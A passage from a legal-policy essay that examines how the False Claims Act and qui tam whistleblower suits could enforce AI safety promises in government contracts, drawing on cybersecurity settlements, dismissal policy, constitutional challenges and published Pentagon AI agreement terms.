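Markus asked for about $19 billion in damages, triple everything the agencies had paid under the contracts. Aerojet said the government had lost nothing. The court rejected both positions and left the amount to the jury. The two sides settled for $9 million on the second day of trial, according to the Justice Department's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million*. Bloomberg Law's *Aerojet Rocketdyne, Whistleblower Settle Cybersecurity Suit* (2022) reported that Aerojet also paid confidential sums for legal fees and to settle a separate dispute with Markus.

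The $9 million settlement was about 0.14 percent of what the agencies had paid. At the same rate, the invented AI developer would owe about $12,800 on its $9 million of invoices, which is less than the minimum penalty for one false claim. One settlement can't establish a typical rate, but this one suggests that relators should not expect triple the contract price when the customer received a working product.

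### False claims about scores and standards

Georgia Tech's Astrolavos Lab did sensitive cyber-defense research for the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. According to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the lab ran no antivirus software on its computers and servers until December 2021. It also had no security plan until at least February 2020, though its contracts required one.

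The university and its research affiliate had also reported a campus-wide security score of 98. The government alleged that the score was false because the campus had no single IT system to score, and that it was for a "fictitious" environment rather than any system that held defense data. It also alleged that submitting a score was a condition of winning the contracts. An AI developer could make a similar false statement by testing a model with all its filters switched on and reporting the results as those of a version that lacks some of them.

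Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team, Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, filed the suit in July 2022. They alleged violations across "hundreds of contracts", but the government, which joined the case in 2024, focused on the one lab, as Arnold & Porter's *School's Back in Session* (2025) notes. The parties settled after mediation, so no court ruled on whether the breaches were material. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with the affiliate labels half of the $875,000 as restitution and records that the affiliate "strictly denies" the allegations.

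Illumina's case is a closer parallel to AI because it concerned the security of the product rather than the contractor's own network. The company sold genome-sequencing machines to federal agencies, including civilian ones. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that the machines' software had security vulnerabilities and that Illumina had no adequate program for finding and fixing them. It also alleged that Illumina had failed to build security into the software's design, had not given the responsible staff enough resources, and had falsely claimed to follow the standards of NIST and the International Organization for Standardization. The whistleblower was Erica Lenore, a former director for platform management. Illumina settled in July 2025, and again no court ruled on materiality.

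The settlement announcement relied on the state of Illumina's security program and on what the company had said about outside standards. It did not name a contract clause that Illumina had broken. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to enforce a voluntary safety framework, because a developer that tells agencies it follows its own published framework is making a similar statement. But a company may settle a weak claim to avoid the cost of a lawsuit, so the case doesn't show that a judge would accept the theory.

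### ILC Dover and the smaller cases

On November 3, 2026, the aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations about their contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The government alleged that between 2018 and 2024 the companies billed for work while knowing that they had not met the contracts' security requirements. It alleged, for example, that they stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards, and that they did not write and update the required security plan for each system. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reported that the whistleblower was Philip Root, ILC's former director of cybersecurity. *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M* (Smoak, 2026) described the settlement as the largest reported in the Justice Department's recent series of cybersecurity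 cases.

ILC Dover's parent company, Ingersoll Rand, did not admit liability. It said that it discovered the problem after buying ILC Dover in June 2024 and that ILC Dover was compliant by October. If so, the new owner took four months to fix a problem that ILC Dover had allegedly neglected for six years, which suggests that the main obstacle was not technical.

Even a limited violation can lead to a settlement. The Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026) concerns one contract and one of Honeywell's networks. Companies that don't deal directly with the government can also face claims. Swiss Automation, an Illinois firm that made metal parts for defense contractors, settled allegations that it had caused false claims by failing to protect drawings of those parts. The Justice Department alleged that the firm knew the security rules also applied to suppliers.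 An AI developer that sells through an integrator could face the same kind of claim if a safety duty applies to it.

The payments and the relators' shares in the five whistleblower cases were:

| Case | Paid | Relator's share | Ruling on materiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne (2022) | $9 million | $2.61 million (29%) | Court left it to the jury, then the parties settled |
| Illumina (2025) | $9.8 million | $1.9 million (19%) | None; settled |
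| Georgia Tech (2025) | $875,000 | $201,250 (23%), for two relators | None; settled |
| Honeywell Aerospace (2026) | $2,042,518 | $375,823 (18%) | None; settled |
| ILC Dover (2026) | $13 million | $2.35 million (18%) | None; settled |

Markus received the largest percentage because he pursued the case without the government taking it over. Most of the relators had worked in cybersecurity, so they could compare what their employer had promised with what it did. Members of an AI company's safety team could make a similar comparison.

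The Justice Department did not allege that anyone had stolen data when it announced the Georgia Tech, Illumina and Honeywell settlements. For AI safety, this is probably the most encouraging feature of these cases, since the point of a safety term is to let someone act before a disaster. But the cases are not a fair sample of cybersecurity suits, because the department publicizes its settlements, while suits that relators quietly drop attract much less attention.

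### IBM and the administration's priorities

The IBM settlement is some evidence that the government would care about a developer's other promises, not only about security terms that protect its own secrets. In April 2026 IBM agreed to pay about $17 million to resolve FCA allegations that it had discriminated through illegal diversity practices. According to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026), IBM denied liability.

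The allegations concerned how IBM treated people, not the price or quality of what it sold. The department still used the FCA, and a company as large as IBM paid rather than fight. A filter against biological weapons has much more to do with the product an agency buys than a contractor's diversity program does, so if breaking anti-discrimination rules can make a contractor's invoices false, the engineer's claim should be easier to accept. However, no court tested the theory in IBM's case.

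The settlement was the first major result of the Civil Rights Fraud Initiative, which the department launched in May 2025 to pursue federal contractors and funding recipients that discriminate unlawfully. The department planned to look closely at diversity programs, which the Trump administration opposes. The National Law Review's *DOJ False Claims Act Priorities* (2025) describes both the initiative and the cybersecurity cases as ways to advance the administration's priorities.

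The Justice Department's priorities can change even during a lawsuit. It declined to join Markus's case in 2018. Linklaters' *The DOJ's SOI in Aerojet RocketDyne and the court's summary judgment opinion* recounts that the department filed a statement on materiality in the same case in 2021, two weeks after it announced the cybersecurity initiative.

An administration that worried about catastrophic AI risks could therefore start an AI safety initiative without waiting for Congress, although it would still need contracts with suitable terms. The next administration could drop the initiative, or use the FCA against developers whose models it considered politically biased. Private relators make enforcement somewhat less dependent on politics. Markus, for example, pursued his case for more than three years after the government declined to join. But his case would probably have been harder to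 pursue if the government had told the court that the security clauses didn't matter.

### Allegations about what AI can do

The first prominent FCA case against an AI company may not concern safety. In November 2026, Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* covered an investigation by the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, into whether a defense AI company had misled military commands about its ability to predict global events. This is an allegation, not a court finding.

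If a company did lie about such a product, the case would be simpler than the engineer's. An agency that buys a forecasting tool is paying for good forecasts, so a false statement about their accuracy would very likely be material. Damages would also be easier to prove, because a tool that can't predict much is worth less to the agency.

Proving that the company lied could still be hard. A forecaster that gives an event a 70 percent chance isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. A relator would need a long record of forecasts, or internal messages showing that the company knew its claims were false. A vague boast about "predicting global events" would be harder to disprove than a specific accuracy figure.

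### Where the analogy fails

The main difference between cybersecurity and AI safety is that defense contractors had a written cybersecurity standard. Aerojet's auditors could count how many of 59 controls were in place. GSA's clause has no such list and prescribes no way to measure whether a change has weakened a model's guardrails. NIST published an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, but it is voluntary and doesn't produce a score.

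Without an agreed test, a developer can often choose one that favors it. Suppose the engineer finds that the filter now blocks 88 percent of dangerous requests instead of 95. The developer could run a different set of requests, find no change, and argue that its test is just as valid. The engineer might still win, especially if she used the developer's normal test. Georgia Tech, by contrast with the developer, could not invent its own scoring system after the government had accused it of reporting a false score.

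A written standard for AI safety would also go out of date quickly and need frequent updates. The Pentagon can enforce the same edition of its security controls for years because antivirus software and security plans remain useful. But a fixed set of dangerous questions would soon be a poor test, since developers could train their models to refuse those questions and little else.

The two kinds of promise also protect different parties. In *Aerojet*, the court reasoned that compliance could matter to the government because the government can't protect its information without knowing how secure its contractors are. A filter against biological weapons mainly protects the public, so the engineer could not simply reuse that argument.

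The engineer's case also depends unusually heavily on the company's failure to give notice, which is the only breach. Georgia Tech, Honeywell and ILC allegedly lacked protections that their contracts required. Markus complained that Aerojet had concealed information, but Aerojet also lacked required controls.

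## Bringing a qui tam suit

An engineer who sues the developer for fraud does so in the government's name, because the government paid the false invoices. Courts therefore require her to have a lawyer. She has at least six years from the violation to file, compared with three years to complain about a reprisal.

### From filing to settlement

The engineer files her complaint in a federal court under seal, so the public can't see it. She gives the government a copy and a written account of her evidence, but the developer gets neither. Judge Willett (2026) explains in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. United States* that the seal lasts 60 days and that a court can extend it for good cause. The government routinely obtains extensions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Issues Guidance to Expedite FCA Investigations Involving Benefits Fraud*. In the Georgia Tech cybersecurity case, the relators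 sued in July 2022 and the government did not join until 2024.

The seal gives investigators time to question the engineer, find out what the agency knew, and demand the developer's records before the developer learns who has accused it. But secrecy has drawbacks for AI safety, because the engineer can't tell the public that she has sued, and the developer may replace the model several times before the seal lifts. The agency can suspend its use of the assistant during this period if the Justice Department tells it about the filter, though an email to the contracting officer would probably alert the agency sooner.

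After investigating, the Justice Department can take over the suit, leave the engineer to pursue it alone, or ask the court to dismiss it. If the department takes over, it has primary responsibility for the case and the engineer has a secondary role. If it declines, she can continue at her own lawyers' expense, and the department can still join later if it shows good cause. Historically, it has joined about a quarter of qui tam suits or fewer. Cases it doesn't join are harder to finance, but Brian Markus won his settlement from Aerojet Rocketdyne without the government joining his suit.

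Most successful suits end in a settlement. When the government runs the case, it can settle over the relator's objection if the court finds the terms fair. A relator who runs the case alone can't drop it without the written consent of the court and the attorney general, so the developer can't end the suit just by paying the engineer.

The only remedy the FCA provides is money, but a settlement can include other promises. The law firm Steptoe reports that the medical device company Semler Scientific agreed to pay nearly $30 million over allegations about tests billed to Medicare and entered into a five-year "Corporate Integrity Agreement." An AI developer could agree to let outsiders test its filters for five years. That would probably do more for safety than the payment, but the government would have to ask for it.

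### What the relator receives

The 1986 amendments to the FCA set the relator's share at 15 to 30 percent of the recovery, as their sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, recalls in *The False Claims Act Works* (2026). The statute divides that range according to who runs the case. The table applies these percentages to a $3 million recovery, slightly more than the highest total calculated for the nine invoices in the invented case.

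| What happens | Relator's share | Amount from $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| The government takes over | 15 to 25 percent | $450,000 to $750,000 |
| The government takes over, but the case rests mainly on public information that the relator did not supply | Up to 10 percent | Up to $300,000 |
| The relator wins or settles alone | 25 to 30 percent | $750,000 to $900,000 |

If the relator succeeds, the developer also has to pay her reasonable legal costs. Her lawyers will usually also take part of her share. The court can reduce her share if she planned and initiated the violation, which could matter to an engineer who weakened the filter herself. If she loses a case that was clearly frivolous, the court can make her pay the developer's legal costs.

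The engineer should expect less than these amounts, because defendants rarely settle for triple damages. Georgia Tech's settlement labeled half the payment as restitution, which implies roughly double damages. On the same terms, the invented developer would pay $1.8 million for a $900,000 loss, and the engineer would receive between $270,000 and $450,000 if the government took over the case.

That is a lot of money, but it may not persuade a senior employee of a leading AI company to sue. The equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk when he left OpenAI was worth nearly twice the largest amount in the table. The reward would be more persuasive in a case about a large defense contract, or for someone who has already lost their job.

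### What can stop a suit early

Another relator may have sued first. Sidley's *Fifth Circuit Panel Produces Three Opinions* (2026) explains that under the first-to-file rule, only the government may bring a related action based on the facts underlying a pending suit. The engineer can't check for an earlier suit, because it may be under seal. If several members of a safety team know about the filter, they have a reason to file together, as the two Georgia Tech relators did, or to race one another to court. A race would discourage them from giving the company time to fix the problem before they sue.

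Judges still disagree about how to apply the first-to-file rule. In March 2026, a divided three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit issued three opinions when it revived a long-running suit against Lockheed Martin that a trial court had dismissed under the rule.

The public disclosure bar may be a bigger problem for AI cases, because journalists follow the leading developers closely. Congress did not want to reward people for repeating public information, so a court must normally dismiss a relator's suit if substantially the same allegations have already appeared in the news media, a congressional hearing, a federal report or investigation, or certain federal court proceedings.

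In October 2026, a federal judge in Washington said the public disclosure bar might apply to a suit accusing the defense contractor Fluor of labor trafficking. The judge noted that "a bunch of stuff" about the company had been circulating before the relator's complaint, according to Law360's *Judge Probes Public Disclosure Bar in Fluor FCA Lawsuit*.

Many courts ask whether the public already knew both what a company had represented and what was true, since fraud consists of the difference between them. Suppose a newspaper reports that the invented developer has weakened its biological weapons filter. The article doesn't reveal that the contract required notice, that the agency received none, or that the developer kept billing, so the engineer's suit should survive. It would be more likely to fail if the article had also disclosed the notice requirement and the missing notice.

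A developer could also try to use its own publications as a defense. Some courts have interpreted "news media" to include almost any public website, so a blog post or system card that mentions the weaker filter might count as news media. But like the newspaper article, it would have to reveal much more than a change in the product.

Even when the bar applies, an "original source" can still sue. The engineer would qualify if, before the article appeared, she had voluntarily told the government what she knew. She could also qualify after publication if she had independent knowledge that materially added to the article and shared that knowledge with the government before suing. Her email to the contracting officer could weaken her case on materiality if the agency kept paying, but it would make her an original source. An engineer who goes to a journalist first gives up this advantage and her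 protection under section 4712.

The government can prevent dismissal on this ground by objecting. In a May 2026 memo on benefits fraud, the Department of Justice told its lawyers to consider objecting when a relator proceeds alone.

Rule 9(b) of the federal court rules also requires the complaint to describe the fraud in detail, and judges expect it to include who did what, when, where and how. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by Deidra Gentry, a sales representative at a rehabilitation hospital, partly because she had not met this standard, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Fifth Circuit Judge Questions Constitutionality of the FCA’s Qui Tam Provision*.

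The engineer can easily give details of the filter, including the date of the change, the test results and her manager's reply. The invoices are harder, because she works on safety and has probably never seen one. Some courts insist on details of at least one actual claim, while others accept detailed allegations of a scheme along with reliable reasons to believe that the company sent claims. A contract that pays $1 million every month is a good reason to believe that the developer billed for it. She also needs evidence that the contract contains the notice duty. The lack of such evidence was the problem with five of Markus's contracts.

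### Taking company documents

Most of the engineer's evidence belongs to the developer, and she has probably signed a confidentiality agreement. Courts give relators some freedom to take documents that show fraud, but they punish indiscriminate copying. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee copied nearly 11 gigabytes of files before she left. The Ninth Circuit saw some merit in an exception to confidentiality agreements for relators, but held that she had taken far too much, and the company won its claim for breach of her agreement.

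The engineer should therefore take only what she needs to support her claim, such as her test results, the record of the threshold change and her emails about it. She doesn't need the model's weights, and she shouldn't take its detailed answers about biological weapons, which could be dangerous if they leaked. Her safest course is to ask a lawyer before copying anything, and to describe the remaining records so that investigators can demand them from the company.

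Federal trade secrets law gives a whistleblower immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, or for including it in a court filing under seal. The immunity doesn't cover breaking into systems she had no permission to use.

Classified evidence is harder to use. Filing under seal doesn't make it lawful for a relator to put classified information in a complaint, because her lawyer and the court's staff may lack clearance. She would have to ask the government how to submit it. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security, and a court may dismiss the suit if the case can't proceed without that evidence. A relator could therefore have strong proof that a developer broke a safety term in a secret military project and still be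 unable to use it.

### Recoveries and filings in fiscal 2025

In the fiscal year ending September 30, 2025, settlements and judgments under the FCA exceeded $6.8 billion, the most in any year. The Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* attributes more than $5.3 billion of this, or about 78 percent, to qui tam suits. Relators filed 1,297 new suits, breaking the record of 980 set a year earlier. The government opened 401 investigations of its own.

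These numbers make the law look more promising for AI safety than it is. More than $5.7 billion came from healthcare, and only about $1.1 billion came from everything else, including defense, other procurement, grants and customs. Two verdicts, against Omnicare and Janssen, accounted for about $2.5 billion of the total, and Janssen has appealed. Steptoe reports that relators were awarded just over $330 million, which is about 6 percent of the qui tam total and far below the statutory minimum of 15 percent. This is probably because the total includes judgments that defendants have not yet paid, and a relator collects nothing until the defendant pays.

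Nearly half of the suits since 2024 have come from "data miners", outsiders who search public data for signs of fraud, according to *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026), so the increase in filings doesn't mean that many more insiders are reporting fraud. Many data miners use AI, and Gejaa Gobena, a former federal fraud prosecutor, told Bantz that he thinks the volume of complaints is overwhelming the government. This could delay the engineer's case, but a complaint from someone who measured the filter herself should stand out among hundreds based on billing statistics.

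Recoveries have also fallen from the 2025 record. Gibson Dunn counted just over $1.8 billion in settlements and judgments announced in the first half of 2026.

### The government's power to dismiss

The government can have a relator's suit dismissed even if it declined to join years earlier. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), Jesse Polansky, a doctor, alleged that a company advising hospitals had helped them overcharge Medicare. The government let him pursue the case alone for several years, then asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the cost of continuing outweighed the likely benefit. The Supreme Court ruled for the government.

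To dismiss a suit, the government must first intervene, and the relator is entitled to a hearing. But judges must give the government's reasons "substantial deference" and grant its request in all but the most exceptional cases. The government can win with a reasonable argument even when the relator has a credible one for continuing. The hearing may be short, and in April 2025 the Fifth Circuit upheld a dismissal even though the trial judge had refused the relator an evidentiary hearing (Arnold & Porter, *The Dust Settles*, 2025).

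The Justice Department rarely used its power to dismiss qui tam suits for most of the FCA's modern history. In 2018 it gave its lawyers seven factors to consider when deciding whether to seek dismissal, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Justice Memorandum Provides Guidance for Evaluating Dismissal* (2018). The factors included interference with an agency's policies and risks to classified information, both of which could arise in an AI case.

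Dismissals then rose sharply in 2025. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Rewrites the Rules on Whistleblower Suits* (2026), a blog post that criticizes the department, cites a letter in which Grassley counted about 25 dismissals that year. The average under the previous administration was about six a year. Morgan Lewis' *Commercial Litigation Branch Head Outlines DOJ Enforcement Priorities, Reinforces (c)(2)(a) Dismissal Authority* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Brenna Jenny, who also speaks for the department on cybersecurity cases, announced a renewed commitment to seeking dismissals.

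On September 18, 2026, the department added this approach to the Justice Manual, its internal rulebook. Department lawyers must now consider dismissal whenever they decline to take over a qui tam suit, and reconsider it as the case proceeds. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said the change would keep enforcement in line with the interests of the United States.

Paul Perkins, who helped oversee the revision before leaving the department, gave further reasons in Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026). He said the number of suits was growing rapidly, partly because relators use AI to find possible fraud, and that the department would consider whether allegations have merit. He expects the department to use its dismissal power "more aggressively", including against suits it had previously left alone. Defendants can also petition the department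 for dismissal. A leading AI developer with good access to the administration could therefore ask officials to end a case it was losing in court.

Critics of the policy worry that the department will discard good cases along with bad ones. Bureaucracy Times objects that officials celebrate the money relators bring in while making it easier to dismiss their suits. Grassley praises the administration's campaign against fraud but has pressed the department about its dismissals. His essay on the 1986 amendments shows why he doesn't want to leave fraud to the department alone. According to a 1981 report, the department had taken civil action in only 28 of the 393 civil fraud cases that other agencies referred to it.

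Law360 Healthcare Authority's *FCA Bar Debates Impact Of Updated Justice Manual* reports that lawyers disagree about how much the new policy will change. Even 25 dismissals is a small number compared with 1,297 new suits. If the department mainly wants to remove weak suits by data miners, the policy poses little risk to a suit by an engineer who has her employer's own test results.

At the same time, the department revised a second part of the manual to restore a policy from the first Trump administration, under which agency guidance can't create legal duties that don't exist in a statute or regulation. The department's lawyers would therefore be wary of a claim that a developer ignored NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. They should be more comfortable with a claim based on GSA's notice duty, because the developer accepted that duty in a contract. This is another reason to put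 a safety promise in the contract itself.

### When the administration opposes a safety term

Brook Jackson's case shows how the government can use its power when a suit conflicts with its policy. Ventavia, which ran three test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, hired Jackson in September 2020. She reported problems with the trial to her supervisors and then to the Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia fired her the day she contacted the agency. In January 2021 she brought a qui tam suit against Pfizer, Ventavia and another company. She later alleged that Pfizer had used manipulated data to get the vaccine authorized, which would have made the government's purchases fraudulent.

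The government at first declined to join the case but told the court it supported dismissal. After Jackson revised her complaint, the government intervened to end the suit. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy, and would burden agencies with demands for documents and testimony. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on November 13, 2026, and Willett wrote that relators' claims "remain the Government's to control."

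The same reasoning could defeat a suit over AI safety. Suppose an agency negotiates a contract that requires a developer to keep a strict filter, and a later administration decides that AI models refuse too many requests. This is realistic, since GSA's March draft would have restricted refusals. An engineer discovers that the developer secretly removed the filter and billed for it anyway, and she sues. The Justice Department could argue that her suit would punish the company for doing what the government now wants. A judge who thought the new policy reckless would still have to defer to the government in all but exceptional circumstances.

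The department's argument would be weaker for invoices from before the policy changed, because the agency was then paying for a filter that it wanted and did not receive. But *Polansky* doesn't require the government to show that a claim is weak. The government can cite the cost of litigation or the disruption of a program that depends on the developer. In Jackson's case, the government thought the allegations were wrong, so that case doesn't show how a court would treat a dismissal based on policy alone.

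Some claims can survive an administration that opposes a safety term. The court barred Jackson from refiling her fraud claims but left the government free to bring them again. In an AI case, a later administration could also bring such claims within the time limit, which ranges from six to ten years. The engineer's retaliation claim would belong to her rather than the government. Jackson lost her retaliation claim for a separate reason. The trial judge found that she had not adequately alleged that she tried to stop fraud on the government, or that Ventavia knew of her efforts.

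The present administration has less reason to oppose a suit over GSA's notice duty, because it wrote that duty. It is more likely to oppose a suit over terms that an agency negotiated on its own, especially if they slow AI adoption or make a model refuse requests that officials consider legitimate.

### The constitutional challenge

Some judges think private people should not be able to sue on the government's behalf. In the 2023 *Polansky* case, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that there were "substantial arguments" that qui tam suits violate Article II of the Constitution, which deals with the president's powers. Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the question deserved attention.

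In 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle of the federal trial court in Tampa was the first judge to strike down the qui tam provisions on this basis. Dr. Clarissa Zafirov had sued her employer and related companies in 2019, alleging that they gave Medicare false diagnosis codes to obtain higher payments. Mizelle held that a relator who enforces federal law in court is an "officer of the United States." The Constitution's Appointments Clause sets out how the government must appoint such officers, and no one had appointed Zafirov. Because Zafirov was the only person pursuing the case, the judge dismissed it.

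The Eleventh Circuit reversed the ruling on September 1, 2026. Judge Branch, who also wrote the *Fuerst* decision, explained in LAW.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026) that an officer must hold a continuing position and a relator doesn't. A relator's role ends with her case, she receives one payment if she wins, and nobody replaces her if she leaves. Branch compared relators to a 19th-century surgeon who was paid for each pension applicant he examined. The Supreme Court did not consider him an officer. Four other appeals courts had already upheld the provisions against the same challenge.

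The decision did not settle two other arguments, which Mizelle must now consider. The first is that qui tam suits violate the Take Care Clause because the president has too little control over relators to see that the laws are faithfully executed, as the clause requires. The second is that the suits violate the Vesting Clause, which gives executive power to the president alone. Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* points out that control dominated the oral argument but hardly featured in the decision.

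Defenders of qui tam suits have a good answer to the objection about control. The government can take over, settle or dismiss a suit, and *Jackson* confirms how difficult it is for a relator to resist. Defenders can also point out that early Congresses passed similar laws, although Mizelle did not think this history was enough. But the more easily an administration can dismiss a suit, the safer the law is from this challenge, and the less a relator can do when the administration doesn't want an AI safety term enforced.

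Other courts may decide the question first. In the Third Circuit, the drug company Janssen is appealing a $1.64 billion judgment in *United States ex rel. Penelow v. Janssen Products*, partly on constitutional grounds. The court heard arguments on March 18, 2026, and then appointed a mediator. A settlement would leave the constitutional question undecided. The case was still pending in October, according to Morrison Foerster.

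A Texas medical practice has raised the same arguments in the Fifth Circuit, as Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* explains. That court upheld qui tam suits in 2001, but two of its judges have recently criticized that ruling. The Justice Department is defending the law in the Texas practice's case, as it did in *Zafirov*.

The Supreme Court declined to take up the issue in May 2026. It needs four votes to hear a case, and Arnold & Porter's *A Continuing Question* (2026) notes that at least three justices have shown interest. The Court would have more reason to take a case if the appeals courts disagreed, but the Eleventh Circuit's reversal removed the immediate prospect of such a disagreement.

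If the Supreme Court struck down qui tam suits, the government could still sue a developer under the FCA over a broken safety term. The engineer could give investigators her evidence but could not pursue the case herself if the government declined to. Suits the government had already taken over would probably be safer than those relators were running alone. Section 4712 would still protect her report, because it doesn't depend on the qui tam provisions.

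### Suits against leading AI developers

The public can't know whether a relator has sued a leading AI developer over a broken safety promise, because of the seal. GSA's clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and even a suit filed that day would normally stay under seal until at least December 18. If the government took as long as it did in the Georgia Tech case, the public might not hear about the suit until 2028. Suits over older promises, such as one alleging that a developer lied about its safety tests to win a contract, could also be under seal.

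The developer might not know either. It would probably suspect a suit if the Justice Department demanded its records, but privately held companies seldom have to announce such demands. Publicly traded companies have to tell investors about important legal proceedings, but a $3 million case would be too small for a company the size of Google to have to disclose. The absence of a public case is therefore weak evidence that nobody has sued.

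## Safety terms in defense agreements with AI developers

Most of the money that could lead to a False Claims Act suit is in defense. Since June 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has made agreements with most of the leading American AI developers, but it has published very little of their wording. The safety terms that are public are mainly use restrictions, which are a much weaker basis for a relator's suit than GSA's notice duty.

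### The agreements since June 2025

The first four agreements were prototype OTs, which pay a company to develop and test something new. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's award in June 2025, and xAI, Anthropic and Google followed in July (Axios, *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*, 2025). Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype OT, and The Decoder reported that all four were prototype OTs.

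A company may bill far less than the $200 million ceiling on its agreement. According to *HQ08832590012*, the page on OpenAI's agreement in the contract database HigherGov, the Pentagon had obligated only $1,999,998 by March 2026. It had also extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027. Even if OpenAI had obtained the full $1,999,998 through false claims for worthless work, triple damages would be just under $6 million.

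The agreements of 2026 put models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the public knows much less about them.

| Agreement | Legal form | Value | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Prototype OT | Up to $200 million announced; about $2 million obligated | Purpose, dates and payments |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Prototype OT | Up to $200 million | Anthropic's outline of the work |
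| Google, July 2025 | Prototype OT | Up to $200 million | General purpose |
| xAI, July 2025 | Prototype OT | Up to $200 million | General purpose |
| xAI, February 2026 | Not public | Not public | That it covers classified systems |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Not public | Not public | Selected wording, with additions from March 2 |
| Google, April 2026 | Amendment to an existing contract | Not public | A few phrases that reached the press |
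| SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, May 2026 | Not public | Not public | The companies' names, the networks, and permission for "lawful operational use" |

Tom's Hardware reported that Google's April deal amended its existing contract, so the deal is an OT if that contract was the 2025 award. The War Department's announcement of the May deals, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, describes them only as "agreements", so any of them could be an OT, a procurement contract, or an addition to either.

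### Which laws reach an other transaction

The FCA applies to OTs because it defines a claim as a request for money "whether under a contract or otherwise". Its retaliation provision also doesn't depend on the form of the agreement.

Section 4701 is a much worse fit. It protects employees of companies with a defense contract or grant, but the statute that authorizes OTs, 10 U.S.C. 4021, describes them as transactions "other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants." A developer whose only defense work was an OT would argue that it wasn't a contractor. An employee could reply that an OT is a contract in the ordinary sense, since both sides exchange binding promises, and that Congress wanted to protect people who report misuse of defense money. The question appears to be open, but I expect most judges would find the developer's argument stronger, because Congress deliberately distinguished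 OTs from contracts.

An employee may avoid this problem if her employer also holds an ordinary contract. OpenAI, for example, sells to civilian agencies through GSA, which could make it a contractor under section 4712. But a violation of law that she reports must relate to a contract, and the violation in her case would relate to an OT. She would probably have to rely on the section's category for reports of public dangers, which doesn't mention contracts.

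The two laws could therefore treat the same engineer differently. If an OT requires a safeguard and the developer secretly removes it but keeps billing, the FCA would protect her efforts to stop the fraud. She might have no protection if she told the inspector general only that the model had become unsafe.

### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI has published more of the wording of its defense agreement than the other developers have of theirs. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes two paragraphs from the February agreement and two further terms from March 2. The table covers them in order.

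| Term | Whom it binds | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| The department may use the system for all lawful purposes | Neither side; it is mainly a permission | Use must fit the law, operational requirements, and safety and oversight protocols |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons | The government | Only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval | The government | Only where the same authorities require approval |
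| Testing before AI goes into autonomous or semi-autonomous systems | Probably the government | Restates a department directive from January 2023 |
| Lawful handling of private information in intelligence work | The government | Restates existing law and directives |
| No unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information | The government | Tied to those same authorities |
| No domestic law enforcement | The government | Except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing, and other laws allow it |
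| No domestic surveillance of Americans (March 2) | The government | Only intentional surveillance |
| No tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies (March 2) | The government | Only deliberate tracking |

None of these terms clearly requires OpenAI to do anything. The testing term comes closest, because it doesn't say who must do the testing. But the directive it cites governs the department's own weapons, so the term is most naturally read as giving that duty to the department. If the developer in the invented case had sold its assistant on these terms, it could have weakened the assistant's biological weapons filter without breaching any of them.

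The restrictions on the government are also weaker than they look. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons. The weapons restriction therefore depends heavily on the department's own policy, and Warren asked whether the department planned to change it.

OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so the department would have to meet the current standards even if it later relaxed them. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the testing directive but not for the "Department policy" that determines when a human must control a weapon.

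The March terms are more useful because they cover personal data that the government buys. According to Warren, the Pentagon regularly acquires huge commercial datasets that include information about Americans. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the terms could exclude information that the military collects while looking for something else.

The February agreement also relies less on OpenAI's own rules than the company's first defense deal did. OpenAI said in 2025 that every use under that deal, a prototype agreement, had to be consistent with its usage policies (Breaking Defense, 2025). The February terms instead permit any lawful use, with listed exceptions.

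### Whether OpenAI owes the government its safeguards

OpenAI argues that its limits don't depend on contract wording alone. It runs the models only in the cloud, with a "safety stack" that includes classifiers, programs that screen for forbidden uses. It says it won't supply models with their "guardrails off" or put them on edge devices, such as computers inside weapons. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work with the government.

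These protections may well be better than a sentence in a contract. But a relator would need to know whether OpenAI owes them to the government, and the company has not published any contract wording that requires them.

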